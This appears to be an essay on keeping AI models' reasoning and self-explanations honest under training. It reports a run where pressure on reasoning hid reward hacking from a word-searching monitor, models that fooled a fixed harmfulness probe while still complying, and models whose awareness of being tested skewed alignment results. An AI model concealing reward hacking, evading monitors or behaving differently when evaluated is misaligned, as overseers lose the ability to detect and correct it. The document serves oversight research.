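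Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

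If hacks increased by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from 112 to about 459. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the use of these words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused their decline.

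These figures concern reasoning the model wrote during the task, not its answers to later questions about its behaviour. But a grader that sees self-explanations could put the same pressure on them. This could happen by accident if human raters prefer a model that describes itself favourably, or if a team adds explanations from its retest to the preference data.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines a similar problem with probes. The researchers started with models that complied with harmful requests and trained them using a harmfulness probe's score as the training signal. When they kept the probe fixed, the models learned activations that the probe classified as harmless but kept complying. When they updated the probe after each training step, harmful responses fell substantially. A newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about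 as well as one trained on the original model, and the researchers found the same for honesty.

Updating worked because the researchers kept refitting the probe to the model's current activations on texts whose labels they knew. The closest equivalent for self-explanations is to compare each report with the model's current behaviour and reward it if it is true, even if the behaviour is unwelcome. The team can penalise the behaviour separately, using evidence that does not come from the report. This is only an analogy, because the model writes its own self-explanations, while a probe is outside the model. Guo and colleagues also consider it an open question whether accurate explanations would survive in a model that had learned to deceive.

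### Why harmless questions may miss the change

If training never penalised a model for mentioning hints, it could keep explaining hints accurately on ordinary hint questions while it stopped reporting that it cheats on coding tests. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test questions concern cheating, and accuracy on them falls from 89% to 64%, roughly the fall in mentioned hacks in Google's run. Overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

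The team should therefore include several hundred tasks where training might have discouraged an honest report, and score them separately. Coding problems with tests that a model can cheat are a good choice, because the team can check the code for cheating without relying on the model's explanation.

False denials should also be counted separately from false admissions. A skill damaged by ordinary fine-tuning will probably produce some of each, whereas a penalty on admissions should produce mainly denials. A stale explanation can also be a false denial if the habit is new. The clearest warning therefore comes from cases where the habit hasn't changed but the model used to admit it and now denies it, because the old explanation would still have been correct.

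If this pattern appears, the team should stop relying on the explanations for that behaviour, find out what the grader could see, and repeat the run from the last version before the penalty. Training the affected model further on explanations is less safe because it might restore honest answers only to questions that resemble the training examples.

### Laboratory practice

Google's analysis includes the main elements of a retest. Google took the same measurements at the beginning and end of a run, checked the solutions as well as the reasoning, and used a second run for comparison. A team testing self-explanations could copy this design, using for comparison an otherwise identical run whose grader never sees the explanations.

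OpenAI has reported that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. A fixed test set is open to the same problem, because a model may come to recognise questions that always use the same format, even if they never enter its training data. The team can guard against this by writing some new questions for each round, based on ordinary use, and testing the saved older versions on them too. If accuracy holds up on the fixed questions but falls on the new ones, and the older versions show no such gap, the fixed set is no longer reliable.

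Saved versions are also useful when better tests appear. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. The benchmark did not exist when the model came out. A team that has kept its old weights can run a new test on every earlier version and find out which training run introduced a problem.
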